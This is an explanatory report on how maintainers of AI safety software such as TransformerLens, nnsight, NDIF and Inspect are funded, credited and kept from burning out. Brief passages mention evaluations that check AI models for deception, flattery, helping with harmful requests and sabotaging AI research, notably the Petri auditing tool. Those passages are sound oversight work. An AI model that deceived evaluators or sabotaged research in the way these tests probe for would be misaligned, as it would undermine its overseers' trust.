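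Regrantors may also understand the software better than a general grantmaker. Neither Nanda nor Hobbhahn needed a long application to explain the problem. Nanda had often heard complaints about the difficulty TransformerBridge was meant to solve, and Hobbhahn's organisation had adopted Inspect. Hobbhahn could also judge Duong from earlier contributions to other libraries.

This knowledge is somewhat biased, because regrantors are more likely to notice the tools that they and their colleagues use. Nanda's public disclosure helps donors judge the decision. A bigger drawback is that the process depends on personal contact, so a maintainer whose users include no regrantors might do equally valuable work and never be considered.

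A small grant also lets both sides try working together before they commit. Hobbhahn risked $10,000 on Duong's first month, whereas a year at Duong's industry salary would have cost $180,000. Duong could find out whether he liked the work without promising to stay. But someone has to be ready to fund the next stage if the trial succeeds. Hobbhahn says Duong's trial did succeed, yet the five unpaid months came after it.

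Regrantors and larger funders would help maintainers by agreeing on that next stage in advance. For example, a regrantor could pay for three months while a larger funder considers a one-year contract, with a decision due before the regrant runs out. The maintainer would still face some risk but would know when to start looking for other work.

### Larger awards in 2026

AI safety has much more charitable money than these small grants suggest. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to the organisation Resolution. Manifund mentions the award because Timaeus, a research group it had funded in 2023, merged with Resolution. The grant wasn't for software maintenance, and it is unclear whether any of it will pay for shared tools.

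Large interpretability grants usually pay for research. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. That would be long enough to give a maintainer some security, but the call was for new methods of detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. A team could perhaps budget for an engineer's salary and improve a shared library as part of the research, but keeping the library working for everyone else would be a side benefit.

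Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $737,000 over two years for an interpretability group led by Atticus Geiger. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* page lists research, open-source course materials and a mentoring programme. The grant is an example of a funder committing to open resources for more than one year, though these were teaching resources. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced a comparable multi-year award in 2026 for the upkeep of TransformerLens, SAELens or Inspect.

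Two new sources of money partly replace the LTFF. EA Funds has started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. Individuals can apply at any time, but the fund focuses on early-stage work, which it describes as support for individuals, new organisations or new projects at existing ones. An engineer maintaining a four-year-old library would have to argue that the work qualifies.

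Lightcone Commons may be a better fit. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several donors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, with later rounds about every three months. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator. Donors who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. This could suit shared software, since no donor has to pay alone for something that benefits everyone. Individuals are eligible. Most LTFF applications have already been transferred to Lightcone Commons with the applicants' permission.

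Maintainers who want larger or longer grants may find it easier to apply through an organisation. Coefficient Giving says that simple grants to established organisations typically get final approval within a few weeks of conditional approval, while unusual arrangements can take longer. A fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money for a project, can provide the legal structure, so the maintainer does not have to found a nonprofit. Alignment Ecosystem Development received its LTFF grant through a fiscal sponsor called Ashgro.

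## How do government budgets pay for maintenance?

Governments pay for these tools in three ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) employs engineers who develop Inspect. It has also paid a nonprofit to maintain Inspect Evals. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, pays Northeastern University to build and run NDIF. The budgets for AISI and NDIF each run for four years and are far larger than the charitable grants. The Inspect Evals contract covered three months, and donors had to add to its funding.

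### AISI's budget, and Inspect's place in it

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so it is funded from that department's budget. DSIT gave it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, the Treasury provided another £240 million. DSIT's spending plans (2025) divide this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30.

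This was a 9% cut in the annual budget, and the new figure doesn't rise with prices. If inflation runs at 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about as much as £56.5 million does in 2026/27. DSIT's total research budget grows faster than inflation over the same period. A footnote to the plans describes AISI's money as enough to "maintain current operations".

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, a 50% increase on its four-year settlement. The announcement doesn't specify the years, but if AISI spent the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it would have £100 million a year in total.

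The published figures don't show how much of this pays for Inspect, because DSIT's plans list AISI as a single line. The share is probably small. DSIT puts AISI's whole technical staff at just over 100, so the Inspect team can't be very large. For illustration, ten engineers at AISI's middle pay level would cost about £1.2 million a year in pay and pension contributions, or 2% of £60 million.

Maintainers paid from a general budget don't have to describe a bug fix as a new project or apply for money before they start on it. If Inspect fails during a test of a new model, an engineer can repair it that day as part of the job. But AISI can just as easily move that engineer to other work, and nobody outside AISI could tell from the accounts.

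AISI has good reasons to maintain Inspect. It runs many of its own tests on the software, and DSIT's annual report presents Inspect as an achievement, calling it "an international reference point for AI evaluations". The Treasury wants the extra £120 million to pay for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. More testing would increase the demands on Inspect, whether or not any of the money goes to its maintainers.

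### How Inspect's creator came to found Meridian Labs

J.J. Allaire has worked on Inspect both inside and outside government. In *Case Study*, written for the open-source industry body OpenUK, Allaire (2024) introduced himself as a staff engineer at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) who led the project. By June 2026, AISI was describing him as a founder at Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that co-develops Inspect.

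He still has a direct role in the software. PyPI, the site from which most people install Python packages, lists 15 projects under his account, including Inspect and Inspect Evals, which normally means he can publish new versions of them. Most of the others extend Inspect, for example by connecting it to coding agents, running its sandboxes on Kubernetes or charting its results.

Meridian Labs also develops Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing evaluation transcripts, and has taken over Petri from Anthropic. In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, puts the tested model through simulated situations, and another, the judge, scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery or helping with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research, so the institute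 now relies on Meridian for more than Inspect.

Anthropic gave Petri away so that people would see its results as independent of any AI company. But Meridian's independence depends partly on who pays its staff. Neither Anthropic nor AISI named Meridian's funders when announcing their work with the nonprofit, and it is unclear whether AISI pays for Meridian's share of the work on Inspect. A nonprofit that relied on one AI company for most of its income would have a weaker claim to independence than one with many donors, even if that company never interfered with the code.

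Ownership of the code is easier to trace for the newer tools. Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents* page lists Meridian as Inspect Scout's author, and the code is in Meridian's GitHub account. Inspect's code is still in a UK government account, according to Ecosyste.ms. That account, UKGovernmentBEIS, is named after a department that the government abolished in 2023. The institute asks researchers to cite it as Inspect's author.

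The copyright in Inspect probably has many owners. The Crown normally owns what civil servants write as part of their jobs, while outside contributors keep the rights to their own code unless they sign them away. Split ownership makes little difference to users or to Meridian under the MIT licence. Control of the GitHub account matters more day to day, because whoever administers it decides who can accept changes to the official version.

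Inspect's maintenance should be more secure with two employers involved. If Meridian ran out of money, AISI would still have the account and some engineers who know the code, and Meridian could carry on if AISI cut its team. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, says METR also contributes code. Private donors paid for two of the months that Anthony Duong spent on the framework. The government therefore gets a good deal of work on Inspect that it doesn't pay for.

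### The Inspect Evals contract

AISI contracted Arcadia Impact to manage Inspect Evals from January 2025. By September 2025, Arcadia Impact had delivered work worth about £110,000. It had also used its own money to pay some contractors, including analysts who built a model for estimating costs. Most public information about the contract comes from Arcadia Impact's appeal to Manifund donors, so it reflects Arcadia Impact's perspective.

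The project gained users and contributors every month, which meant more pull requests to review. Arcadia Impact asked AISI to raise its capacity from 1.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) to 3.0. Instead, the contract for September to November 2025 came to £53,000 and paid for only 1.2 FTE. Arcadia Impact attributed this to budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax (VAT).

VAT is a sales tax of 20% that a supplier normally adds to its price and passes on to the tax authority. In this contract, Arcadia Impact had to take the tax out of the total instead. The £53,000 seems to be what remained. Arcadia Impact wrote that another $50,000, then worth about £37,000, would bring its budget to £90,000, and the sum works only if it could spend the whole £53,000. On that reading, AISI's total payment was

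£53,000 × 1.2 = £63,600

and £10,600 of it went back to the government as tax.

The tax may explain nearly all of the reduction in the existing team. If AISI had kept its total payment the same and staff costs hadn't changed, 20% VAT alone would have cut capacity from 1.5 FTE to 1.25 (1.5 / 1.2). Budget limits would then account for only the drop from 1.25 to 1.2, though they presumably also explain why AISI didn't agree to double the team.

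**Response times.** Users and contributors had complained about slow replies, so Arcadia Impact had set targets, which contributors endorsed:

- a first response to a pull request within three days;
- any further response within 24 hours;
- a response to a bug report within three days, usually with the bug fixed.

It also tried to keep some time free for urgent requests from important users, who sometimes needed help within about a day.

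Arcadia Impact calculated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering work to meet the targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The proposal doesn't give a period for these figures, but they are almost certainly weekly, because 1.2 FTE at a standard 37.5 hours a week is exactly 45 hours. At that rate, 68 hours is about 1.8 FTE.

Even 68 hours would have covered only routine replies at current demand, leaving no time for urgent requests or for improvements that users wanted, such as changing a test's scorer without editing the source code or running a test on hundreds of machines at once. Arcadia Impact therefore asked for 3.0 FTE. Without more money, it expected either to cut its engineers, which would stop most reviews and bug fixes, or to lose much of its management.

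Arcadia Impact asked Manifund donors for $50,000 in bridge funding and received it. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over in the long term, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The donations made up about 41% of the project's budget for those three months.

At £53,000 a quarter, the contract would have cost £212,000 for a full year, about 0.3% of AISI's £66 million. Five people from four AISI teams wrote statements for the proposal, and one of them, Joe Skinner, called Inspect Evals "core to the work I do as a researcher".

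A likely explanation is that one team was paying for something the whole institute used. Arcadia Impact wrote that the money came from the AISI team that had funded the project since it began. That team would have paid for all of a bigger contract, while most of the benefit would have gone to its colleagues and to outsiders. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, based its version of the cybersecurity test Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, but Arcadia Impact's budget included no US government money.

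Generality Labs, which builds tools for evaluating the risks of advanced AI and the measures against them, had replaced Arcadia Impact by November 2026. The package still lists AISI as its author, but the release page has no information on when Generality Labs took over or who pays for the work now.

The new maintainer has more to look after, because Inspect Evals grew from more than 90 evaluations in September 2025 to more than 200 by June 2026. The rule that only approved contributors may submit code probably helps, because outside pull requests accounted for much of the work that Arcadia Impact couldn't keep up with. The rule is cheaper than hiring another engineer, but users who could fix a problem themselves may have to wait for someone else to do it.

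### The US award to NDIF

In 2024, NSF announced $9 million for NDIF through a cooperative agreement (award 2408455), a type of federal award in which the agency expects to stay more closely involved than it would with an ordinary grant. The agreement runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, so the announced total averages $2.25 million a year.

NSF committed the money in stages. The *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* record on HigherGov, a site that tracks US government awards, shows an initial commitment of $1,609,400. By 12 August 2025, less than a third of the way through the term, the total had reached $6,191,643. That was 69% of the announced sum, so commitments were well ahead of an even pace.

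NSF had not yet committed about $2.8 million of the award. The agency doesn't have to pay the full amount it announces, and later instalments usually depend on the project's progress and on Congress providing the money. If Northeastern spent at a steady rate, the $6.2 million already committed would last until about the end of January 2027. A university can plan around this, but it may hesitate to promise an engineer a job that would outlast the money it already has.

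The award pays for upkeep as well as the computing service itself, the open-source library for writing experiments, and a national training programme. NDIF is organising the programme's online courses and workshops with a network of 63 universities and colleges. The award description has no separate amount for maintenance, so an engineer who spends a week tracking down a fault in the server is using money that could have paid for a new feature or a workshop.

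NDIF also needs the Illinois cluster, which NSF funds separately from the Northeastern award, through its wider computing programme. Renewing the award wouldn't be enough to keep NDIF running if the cluster closed or its processors were assigned to other projects.

Neither NSF's announcement nor the award description includes a plan for after April 2028. Universities can often get extra time to spend leftover money, but this wouldn't fund the service for long. nnsight would be easier to maintain than NDIF, because researchers can run it on their own machines and other people can develop the code. NDIF has to pay for staff and processors every month, and if it shut down, researchers without large machines would lose access to the biggest models.

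### How secure is the money?

The three arrangements differ most in how long they last:

| | AISI | Inspect Evals contract | NDIF award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Government staff, with Meridian Labs | Contractors at Arcadia Impact | University staff |
| Public money | £240 million, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | £53,000 | $9 million announced; $6.2 million committed by August 2025 |
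| Period | April 2026 to March 2030, for the £240 million | September to November 2025 | May 2024 to April 2028 |
| What it covers | The whole institute | Managing and maintaining Inspect Evals | Service, library and training |

The government can change a four-year settlement. DSIT calls its figures a guide and intends to move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and reduce investment that isn't producing the expected results. AISI gained from this kind of flexibility in October 2026 but could lose from it in a bad year.

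Contractors are the easiest people to cut because a manager can shorten the next contract or let it expire, whereas reducing permanent staff takes longer and usually involves notice and redundancy pay. Arcadia Impact, a supplier to AISI, lost capacity even though the institute had £66 million that year, more than the original plans allowed for any of the following four years.

In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand research grants, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for the next financial year. Congress kept most of the funding. HigherGov still listed the NDIF award as ongoing that August, but a maintainer whose salary depends on yearly instalments has reason to follow the budget debates.

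A longer contract would have given the Inspect Evals team more security, but might have been harder to award. In 2025 a UK central government body generally had to hold a full competition for a services contract worth about £140,000 or more, with VAT included. A year's work at the autumn rate would have cost about £254,000, including VAT. Competitions protect taxpayers and give other suppliers a fair chance, but they take months, and the people who know the code might lose. Arcadia Impact didn't mention this rule as a cause of its difficulties.

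The VAT problem is easier to avoid. A nonprofit used to grants may never have had to charge VAT, because a genuine grant is normally outside the tax. Once it sells a service to the government, a quoted budget of £60,000 could leave £60,000 for staff or only £50,000, depending on whether it includes VAT. The nonprofit should settle this before it promises a number of hours.

AISI has so far survived several political changes. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set it up in 2023, and the Labour government that followed renamed it and later increased its budget. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as a model for other countries. That reputation probably helps when ministers decide what to fund.

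The UK AI Security Institute's focus has moved towards security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* interpreted the appointment of Adam Beaumont as interim director as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. The Treasury announced the £120 million under the heading of AI security, alongside money for biosecurity and cyber defence. This shift is less of a threat to Inspect than to some of the research that uses it, because a test of hacking skills needs the same sandboxes, model connections and logs as a test for deception. In Inspect Evals, by contrast, tests on less favoured subjects could lose their maintainers.

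Founders Pledge, a charitable funder, considers Britain's AI safety infrastructure "politically vulnerable" and has paid for polling and communications to defend it. It was explaining its own grant, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but AISI's legal position supports the concern. AISI is part of a government department, DSIT, and has no founding Act of Parliament, so ministers could shrink it or merge it with another body without passing a law. DSIT was planning to absorb the UK Space Agency, a much larger organisation, in April 2026.

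When NSF announced its award to NDIF, NSF programme director Eleni Miltsakaki linked the project to President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The award continued, perhaps because NSF had also justified it as a way to give American researchers access to large models and to train an AI workforce, goals that politicians of both parties can support. Maintainers who apply for public money would be wise to have more than one justification.

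An engineer considering one of these jobs should ask when its funding ends as well as what it pays. Someone who joins AISI in January 2027 will have more than three years before the settlement runs out. Someone who joins NDIF that month would have 16 months, and the university would need to start looking for the next award almost immediately.

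## Does maintenance earn as much credit as research?

Maintenance earns less formal credit than research. Researchers build a reputation mainly through authorship and citation, and the standard citations for TransformerLens, nnsight and Inspect leave out some or all of the tools' current maintainers. Maintainers get more recognition from users, who see their names on release notes and in replies to bug reports. It is harder to judge how much maintenance counts in hiring and promotion, and for AI safety tools the evidence is only anecdotal.

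### What the tools' developers ask researchers to cite

The TransformerLens maintainers ask researchers to cite the library as a 2022 work by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom. They still asked for this after version 3.0 came out in April 2026, by which time Jonah Larson had taken over from Bryce Meyer. The web page that gives the citation names Larson and Meyer at the top, but the citation doesn't include them.

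An early copy of the TransformerLens page listed only Nanda in its citation entry, which he called "my best guess for how citing software works". The project later added Bloom's name. Other writers tend to repeat the credits they find. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, describes the library and names only Nanda, as its original developer.

The Northeastern team took the usual academic route, presenting NNsight and NDIF in a paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2025). Its twenty authors include engineers, who get the same kind of credit as researchers, but only if they joined in time to be listed. The nnsight maintainers ask users to cite the 2024 preprint, which also has twenty authors. Sumeet Multani is only on the preprint and Dmitrii Troitskii is only on the conference version, so each gets credit only when a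 researcher cites the version that lists them. The team has since replaced the paper's central design, and an engineer who joined to work on the new design wouldn't be on either list.

Inspect's citation file, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* listing, lists only the UK AI Security Institute as author. Individual engineers get no credit from it, including J.J. Allaire, who created the framework. Citations can also get the institute's name wrong. *Mimir* (2026), a paper about a small language model, gives it correctly, but the reference list of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) has "U. AI Security Institute", as if U were a person's initial.

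| Tool | Who the requested citation names | What someone who joins later gets |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Nanda and Bloom | Nothing, unless the project adds their name |
| nnsight and NDIF | Twenty authors of a 2024 paper | Nothing, unless they help write a new paper |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | The same as the founder: no personal credit |

Inspect's approach to credit is the fairest to both early and late contributors, but it is the least useful to an engineer who needs a publication list. It also omits Meridian Labs, which now co-develops Inspect.

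Writing a new tool is a more reliable way to earn citations than maintaining an old one. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a small package that gives nnsight users standard names for the parts of different models. Dumas is the paper's only author, and the package's PyPI page includes a request to cite it. Meyer worked on a much larger library for about two years but is not named in its citation. Some papers do cover maintenance, such as the one on Inspect Evals that Abbas and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, but its three authors are a small fraction of the people who worked on the collection.

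### How often papers cite the software they use

Even a perfect citation entry helps only if researchers use it. In April 2026, researchers, developers, librarians and journal editors discussed this problem at a NASA-funded workshop. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier counts. In a manual analysis of 90 biology articles, only 31–43% of software mentions included a formal citation. Larger studies found rates as low as 16–25%. These studies could count only software that researchers mentioned, so the true rates are probably lower.

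Formal citations can also fail to identify the software. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) reports a 2023 study in which 22.3% of formal software citations pointed directly to the software and 69.6% pointed to an article about it. Only about 66% of the direct citations identified the code. The database Semantic Scholar dropped 22.9% of direct software references.

These rates give a rough idea of how much credit gets through. Starting from 1,000 mentions of software and the lowest citation rate, the number of direct, identifiable citations left in the database would be

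1,000 × 0.16 × 0.223 × 0.66 × 0.771 ≈ 18

At the highest rate, 43%, it would be about 49. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the figures come from different samples and fields, and machine-learning authors may behave differently from biologists.

The loss matters more for TransformerLens and Inspect than for nnsight, because the developers of the first two ask users to cite the software directly, and databases handle such citations badly. Databases can count a citation of the nnsight paper like any other article citation and add it to the records of all twenty authors. For now, a project that wants its credit counted is better off with a paper, even though the list of people who receive that credit is then fixed.

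### Ways to credit people who join later

A working group of the research-communication organisation FORCE11 published the Software Citation Principles in 2016. The principles say that software deserves citation on the same basis as a paper, and that a citation should credit all contributors and identify the specific version used. The TransformerLens entry has a web address and a year, but no version number or DOI (a permanent identifier that databases can track).

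Separate citations for each version would solve much of the problem. Zenodo, a free archive run by CERN, can give every release its own DOI and author list, plus one DOI for the software as a whole. The early versions of TransformerLens could still list Nanda and Bloom as authors, and version 3.0 could list Meyer and Larson. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (2026) recommends crediting everyone who made a meaningful contribution to the software, including through testing, documentation and sustained maintenance, whether or not they wrote the associated paper.

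The drawback is more work for the maintainer, who has to decide which contributions are meaningful and update the citation file. Zenodo's standard link to GitHub doesn't supply a release's DOI before archiving it, so the archived copy can't include its own DOI without an extra tool. Inspect's developers published eleven versions in October 2026, so its citations could also be scattered over dozens of entries unless databases grouped them.

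Software journals offer another route to credit. Reviewers for the *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) examine the code itself, and the authors get a short article that others can cite. But *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) suggests that these articles don't credit everyone either. Its dataset includes 2,336 JOSS articles, with 7,105 authors and 11,362 developer accounts, or roughly three authors and five accounts per article. Some of those accounts made trivial changes, and others joined after publication, too late to be included in a fixed author list.

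Many journals also print contributor-role statements, usually based on CRediT, a scheme of 14 roles, including one for software. Unlike a plain author list, such a statement would show which of nnsight's twenty authors wrote the code. It wouldn't help an engineer who isn't an author, since journals normally assign roles only to listed authors.

### Do people who write research code become authors?

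Brown and colleagues tried to measure how often papers' author lists leave out people who wrote the code. They collected 138,596 papers with matching code repositories and trained a model to match GitHub accounts to authors. Of the 19,900 papers left after filtering, 5,694 (28.6%) had at least one code contributor who didn't match any author.

That figure is too high. The researchers examined 200 of the unmatched people and judged that 39% really were non-authors and 30.5% were probably authors whom the model had missed. The rest were unclear. Applying those proportions to the 28.6% gives between 11% and 20% of papers, or a little more because some papers had several unmatched people. Many of the true non-authors had made only small contributions, which might not merit authorship under any rule.

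However, the study provides little evidence about maintenance, because Brown and colleagues removed any project whose code had changed more than 90 days after its paper appeared. This made it easier to link the code to the paper, but it would exclude a library like TransformerLens, which has had four years of updates. The omission of contributors could be much more common in long-lived tools, but we can't tell from this dataset.

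They also compared authors' h-indexes. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Among researchers with similar numbers of publications, those who contributed code to every paper had an h-index about 62% lower than those who never did.

Seniority probably explains much of this gap. In many fields the first author is a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. In this study, 69.8% of first authors had written code, compared with 7.6% of last authors. Older researchers have also had longer to collect citations. When Brown and colleagues compared only people who were usually first authors, the gap for constant coders shrank to about 22%, and those who coded for fewer than half of their papers had a 15% higher h-index than those who never coded. The data fit the idea that specialising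 in code somewhat reduces the academic credit researchers receive, but they don't show that a given person who switched would receive less.

### Who is visible to users?

Users often know a maintainer's name even when the papers they write don't include it. Larson wrote the version 3.0 release notes in the first person, described what he planned to build next and promised a user survey. One supporter of Meyer's 2025 funding request said he answered community questions on Slack and gave users detailed progress updates. Unlike a paper's author list, which is fixed at publication, that kind of reputation grows with each month of work.

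Credit for maintenance is weaker when an organisation presents the work. AISI announced Inspect Evals under Allaire's byline. Generality Labs, the current maintainer, names only organisations in its short description of the project. Outsiders may not know which organisation to credit. Jay once had to explain on a forum that the Inspect and Inspect Evals teams were separate.

GitHub has a better record of individuals' work. By around September 2025, people and automated programs had opened 1,613 pull requests for Inspect, according to Ecosyste.ms. Two accounts under Allaire's name opened 655 of them and one other account opened 345, together 62% of the total. A prospective employer can see these contributions and read the code.

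Pull request counts still favour people who write code over people who review it. If a maintainer spends a day finding the flaw in someone else's change, the pull request counts only towards the other person's total. Response times reflect this work better. Inspect's pull requests took about 24 hours to close on average and its issues took nine days, but an individual maintainer can't easily claim credit for project-wide averages.

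### Measuring how much people use TransformerLens

A maintainer who can't point to citations may try to show that many people use the tool, but the three common measures of usage can each be badly wrong.

| Measure | TransformerLens | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 19,350 a week in late April 2026 | Automated tests and repeat installations | People who share one installation |
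| Dependent repositories | More than 500 in 2025 | Abandoned projects and course exercises | Private code and unpublished notebooks |
| Citations | No reliable public total | Papers that cite the library without using it | Informal mentions and work outside papers |

The weekly download figure comes from DepScope's *transformer-lens* listing and would add up to about a million a year. The number of users is certainly far smaller. Developers often set up projects to run a test on a fresh machine after every change, and each test downloads the library again. A project that ran ten such tests each weekday would add 50 downloads a week, so 387 such projects could produce the whole weekly total without anyone installing the library by hand. Most of the 500 dependent projects are surely less active, but nobody can tell from the total how much of it is automatic.

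People inflate the count too. A student working through a tutorial in a temporary online notebook may reinstall the library every evening. But a research group that installs it once on a shared cluster adds only one download, however many people use it.

Some download services let users filter the figures. In an example from the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the testing tool pytest had 26.2 million downloads in 30 days, of which 24.3 million came through pip, the standard installer. Counting only pip downloads excludes copies made by mirror sites but still includes downloads by automated tests. According to pepy.tech's *torchlens* page, the download chart for TorchLens, a similar interpretability package, includes automated test traffic. TorchLens had 14,659 downloads in 30 days, an average of 489 a day, but only 142 on the latest day, so a single week's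 figure can mislead.

Comparisons between tools are somewhat safer, because the same distortions affect both. DepScope lists 6,807 weekly downloads for nnsight in March 2026, about a third of the TransformerLens figure. But the TransformerLens count is from the month version 3.0 came out, when many projects would have been testing the update. nnsight users may also do most of their work on a few long-running installations. Still, the comparison suggests that the tool with a conference paper isn't necessarily the one more people install.

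**Dependent repositories** are public projects whose code requires the library, so they are better evidence that someone built something with it. The figure of 500 is a supporter's count from 2025, and the number may have grown since. Automatic counts can miss them all. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1.94 million monthly downloads for Inspect but no dependent repositories or packages, although Inspect Evals can't run without it.

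Counting citations of a tool would require searching papers' full text as well as their reference lists. This is easier for TransformerLens, which has a distinctive name, than for Inspect, an ordinary English word that would bring up many unrelated papers. *The software space of science* (2026) notes that automated searches of this kind are often noisy and have difficulty distinguishing papers that used a program from those that only mentioned it.

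All three measures describe the tool, so they don't show who keeps it working. A library can have a million downloads a year because of a design from 2022, a repair from last month, or both. A maintainer can make a more convincing case by showing what changed during their time, such as the increase from about 200 supported models to thousands in TransformerLens 3.0.

### Does maintenance count towards a job or promotion?

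Research software engineers at universities generally say promotion is difficult. The UK's Software Sustainability Institute surveyed 1,324 of them in 44 countries in 2022. According to *Requirements Engineering for Research Software* (2024), they were mostly satisfied with their jobs but felt they had limited prospects for promotion and limited recognition outside their own group. In a workshop report, Van-Lane and colleagues likewise judge that most institutions give software "minimal" weight in promotion, but they give no survey figures to support this.

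Universities can change this without waiting for citation habits to improve. *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026) describes the separate career ladder that Princeton designed for research software engineers. A ladder like this lets an employer promote someone for good engineering. It would matter most at places like Northeastern, where NDIF's engineers work beside academics whose careers depend on papers.

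The survey is a poor guide to the rest of the field because only 6% of respondents worked for private companies, while many AI safety engineers work for nonprofits, AI companies or a government institute. AISI selects its Inspect engineers mainly for their coding and teamwork, so a missing citation may matter little there. Hobbhahn likewise judged Duong by his earlier code. In cases like these, a public record of accepted changes serves much the same purpose as a researcher's publication list.

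Senior researchers do notice and praise maintenance. Callum McDougall, who created the widely used ARENA interpretability tutorials, called running libraries like TransformerLens "a neglected and difficult task" and said Meyer was doing it very well. Nanda also backed Meyer publicly. But both men were supporting a funding request for a tool they benefited from, so their praise doesn't show how a hiring committee would rank a maintainer against someone with several papers.

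The later careers of people who built these tools don't clearly show that maintenance earns as much credit as research. Nanda went on to Google DeepMind, but his research could explain that without TransformerLens, since ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* page lists 46 publications. Bloom, who moved to a senior research role at AISI, also did research alongside his software. Allaire already had an open-source record from RStudio and, as OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes, Quarto. All three also created a tool, which brings more recognition than taking over an existing one.

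Matt Fisher's move from volunteer to senior engineer on Inspect Evals is more direct evidence that maintenance can lead to a paid job, but it is one case, and the job was on the same project. People whose maintenance work didn't help their careers are also less likely to have a public profile that mentions it. Nobody appears to have compared the later jobs of AI safety maintainers with those of researchers who started at a similar level, so the claim that employers undervalue maintenance is plausible for universities but unproven elsewhere.

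An engineer who may want an academic post later should ask about authorship before accepting a maintenance role. A project can easily promise to name its current maintainers in the citation for each major version, or to include them on the next paper. Someone who expects to stay in engineering needs this less, but should keep a list of the reviews, repairs and releases they handled, because most of them won't show up in the usual counts.

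## Why do maintainers burn out or leave, and what happens to the tool?

Burnout is only one of many reasons maintainers stop. In one large survey, open-source maintainers who had quit or considered quitting mentioned other priorities or loss of interest more often than burnout. The tool's future then depends largely on whether one other person is able and willing to take over. At TransformerLens, someone has done so three times since 2022.

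### What burnout means

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment that build up over months of stress at work. The World Health Organization attributes it to poorly managed stress, not to an illness of the worker. Researchers measure it with questionnaires. The best established is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which covers emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory is free and covers only exhaustion and disengagement, which researchers average into one score.

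Turnover means that somebody stops working on a project, perhaps because they found a better job, reached the end of a grant or became interested in something else. But a burnt-out maintainer may stay for years. Breaks make departures harder to identify. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 18 open-source projects in which every core developer took at least one break and 45% stopped contributing for a year or more. Developers who had stopped had a 35–55% chance of coming back.

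The most disengaged people are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, and questionnaires can't measure how somebody felt two years ago. *BurnRiSc* (Sanko, Tian and Guizani, 2026) estimates burnout risk from public GitHub activity to get around both problems. It calculates 14 signals for each month, such as how much of a person's activity falls outside their usual hours, how many changes they make and how flat their writing has become. It compares each signal with the same person's past, then combines them into a score between 0 and 1.

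The score was tested on 68 contributors to ten projects. Ten had publicly said they were burnt out, twelve had sharply reduced their activity, and the remaining 46, the comparison group, had done neither. For six of the ten who disclosed burnout, the score rose and stayed high for at least three months beforehand, giving 6 to 15 months' warning. Counting single-month peaks as well raised this to eight. The score also crossed the threshold for 11 people in the comparison group, some of whom may have been burnt out without saying so.

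This is promising, but the researchers fitted the weights to the same ten people they were trying to detect. When they left out each of the ten in turn and refitted the weights, seven still ranked above the cutoff. One of the two most heavily weighted signals was a fall in the number of changes, which would also happen if a healthy maintainer started a new job, so the score may partly be detecting turnover.

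Sanko and colleagues present it as a screening tool, not a diagnosis, and warn projects against using it to evaluate contributors, who might then hide signs of burnout. It needs three years of a contributor's activity, so it couldn't yet assess someone who joined a project in 2025.

### What surveys of maintainers have found

Tidelift, a company that paid open-source maintainers and sold services to businesses using their software, surveyed maintainers in 2021, late 2022 and mid-2024. Grams's *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* reports that in the 2024 survey, which had more than 400 respondents, 60% had quit or considered quitting their maintenance work. The earlier figures were 59% and 58%. These differences are too small to show a change, since the margin of error for a survey of this size would be about five percentage points even with a random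 sample.

The 2022 survey is more useful because it separates people who quit from people who only thought about it. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* puts them at 22% and 36%. These people had quit or considered quitting at least one project, so they hadn't necessarily left open source. Their most common reasons were:

- other things in life or work took priority (54%);
- they had lost interest (51%);
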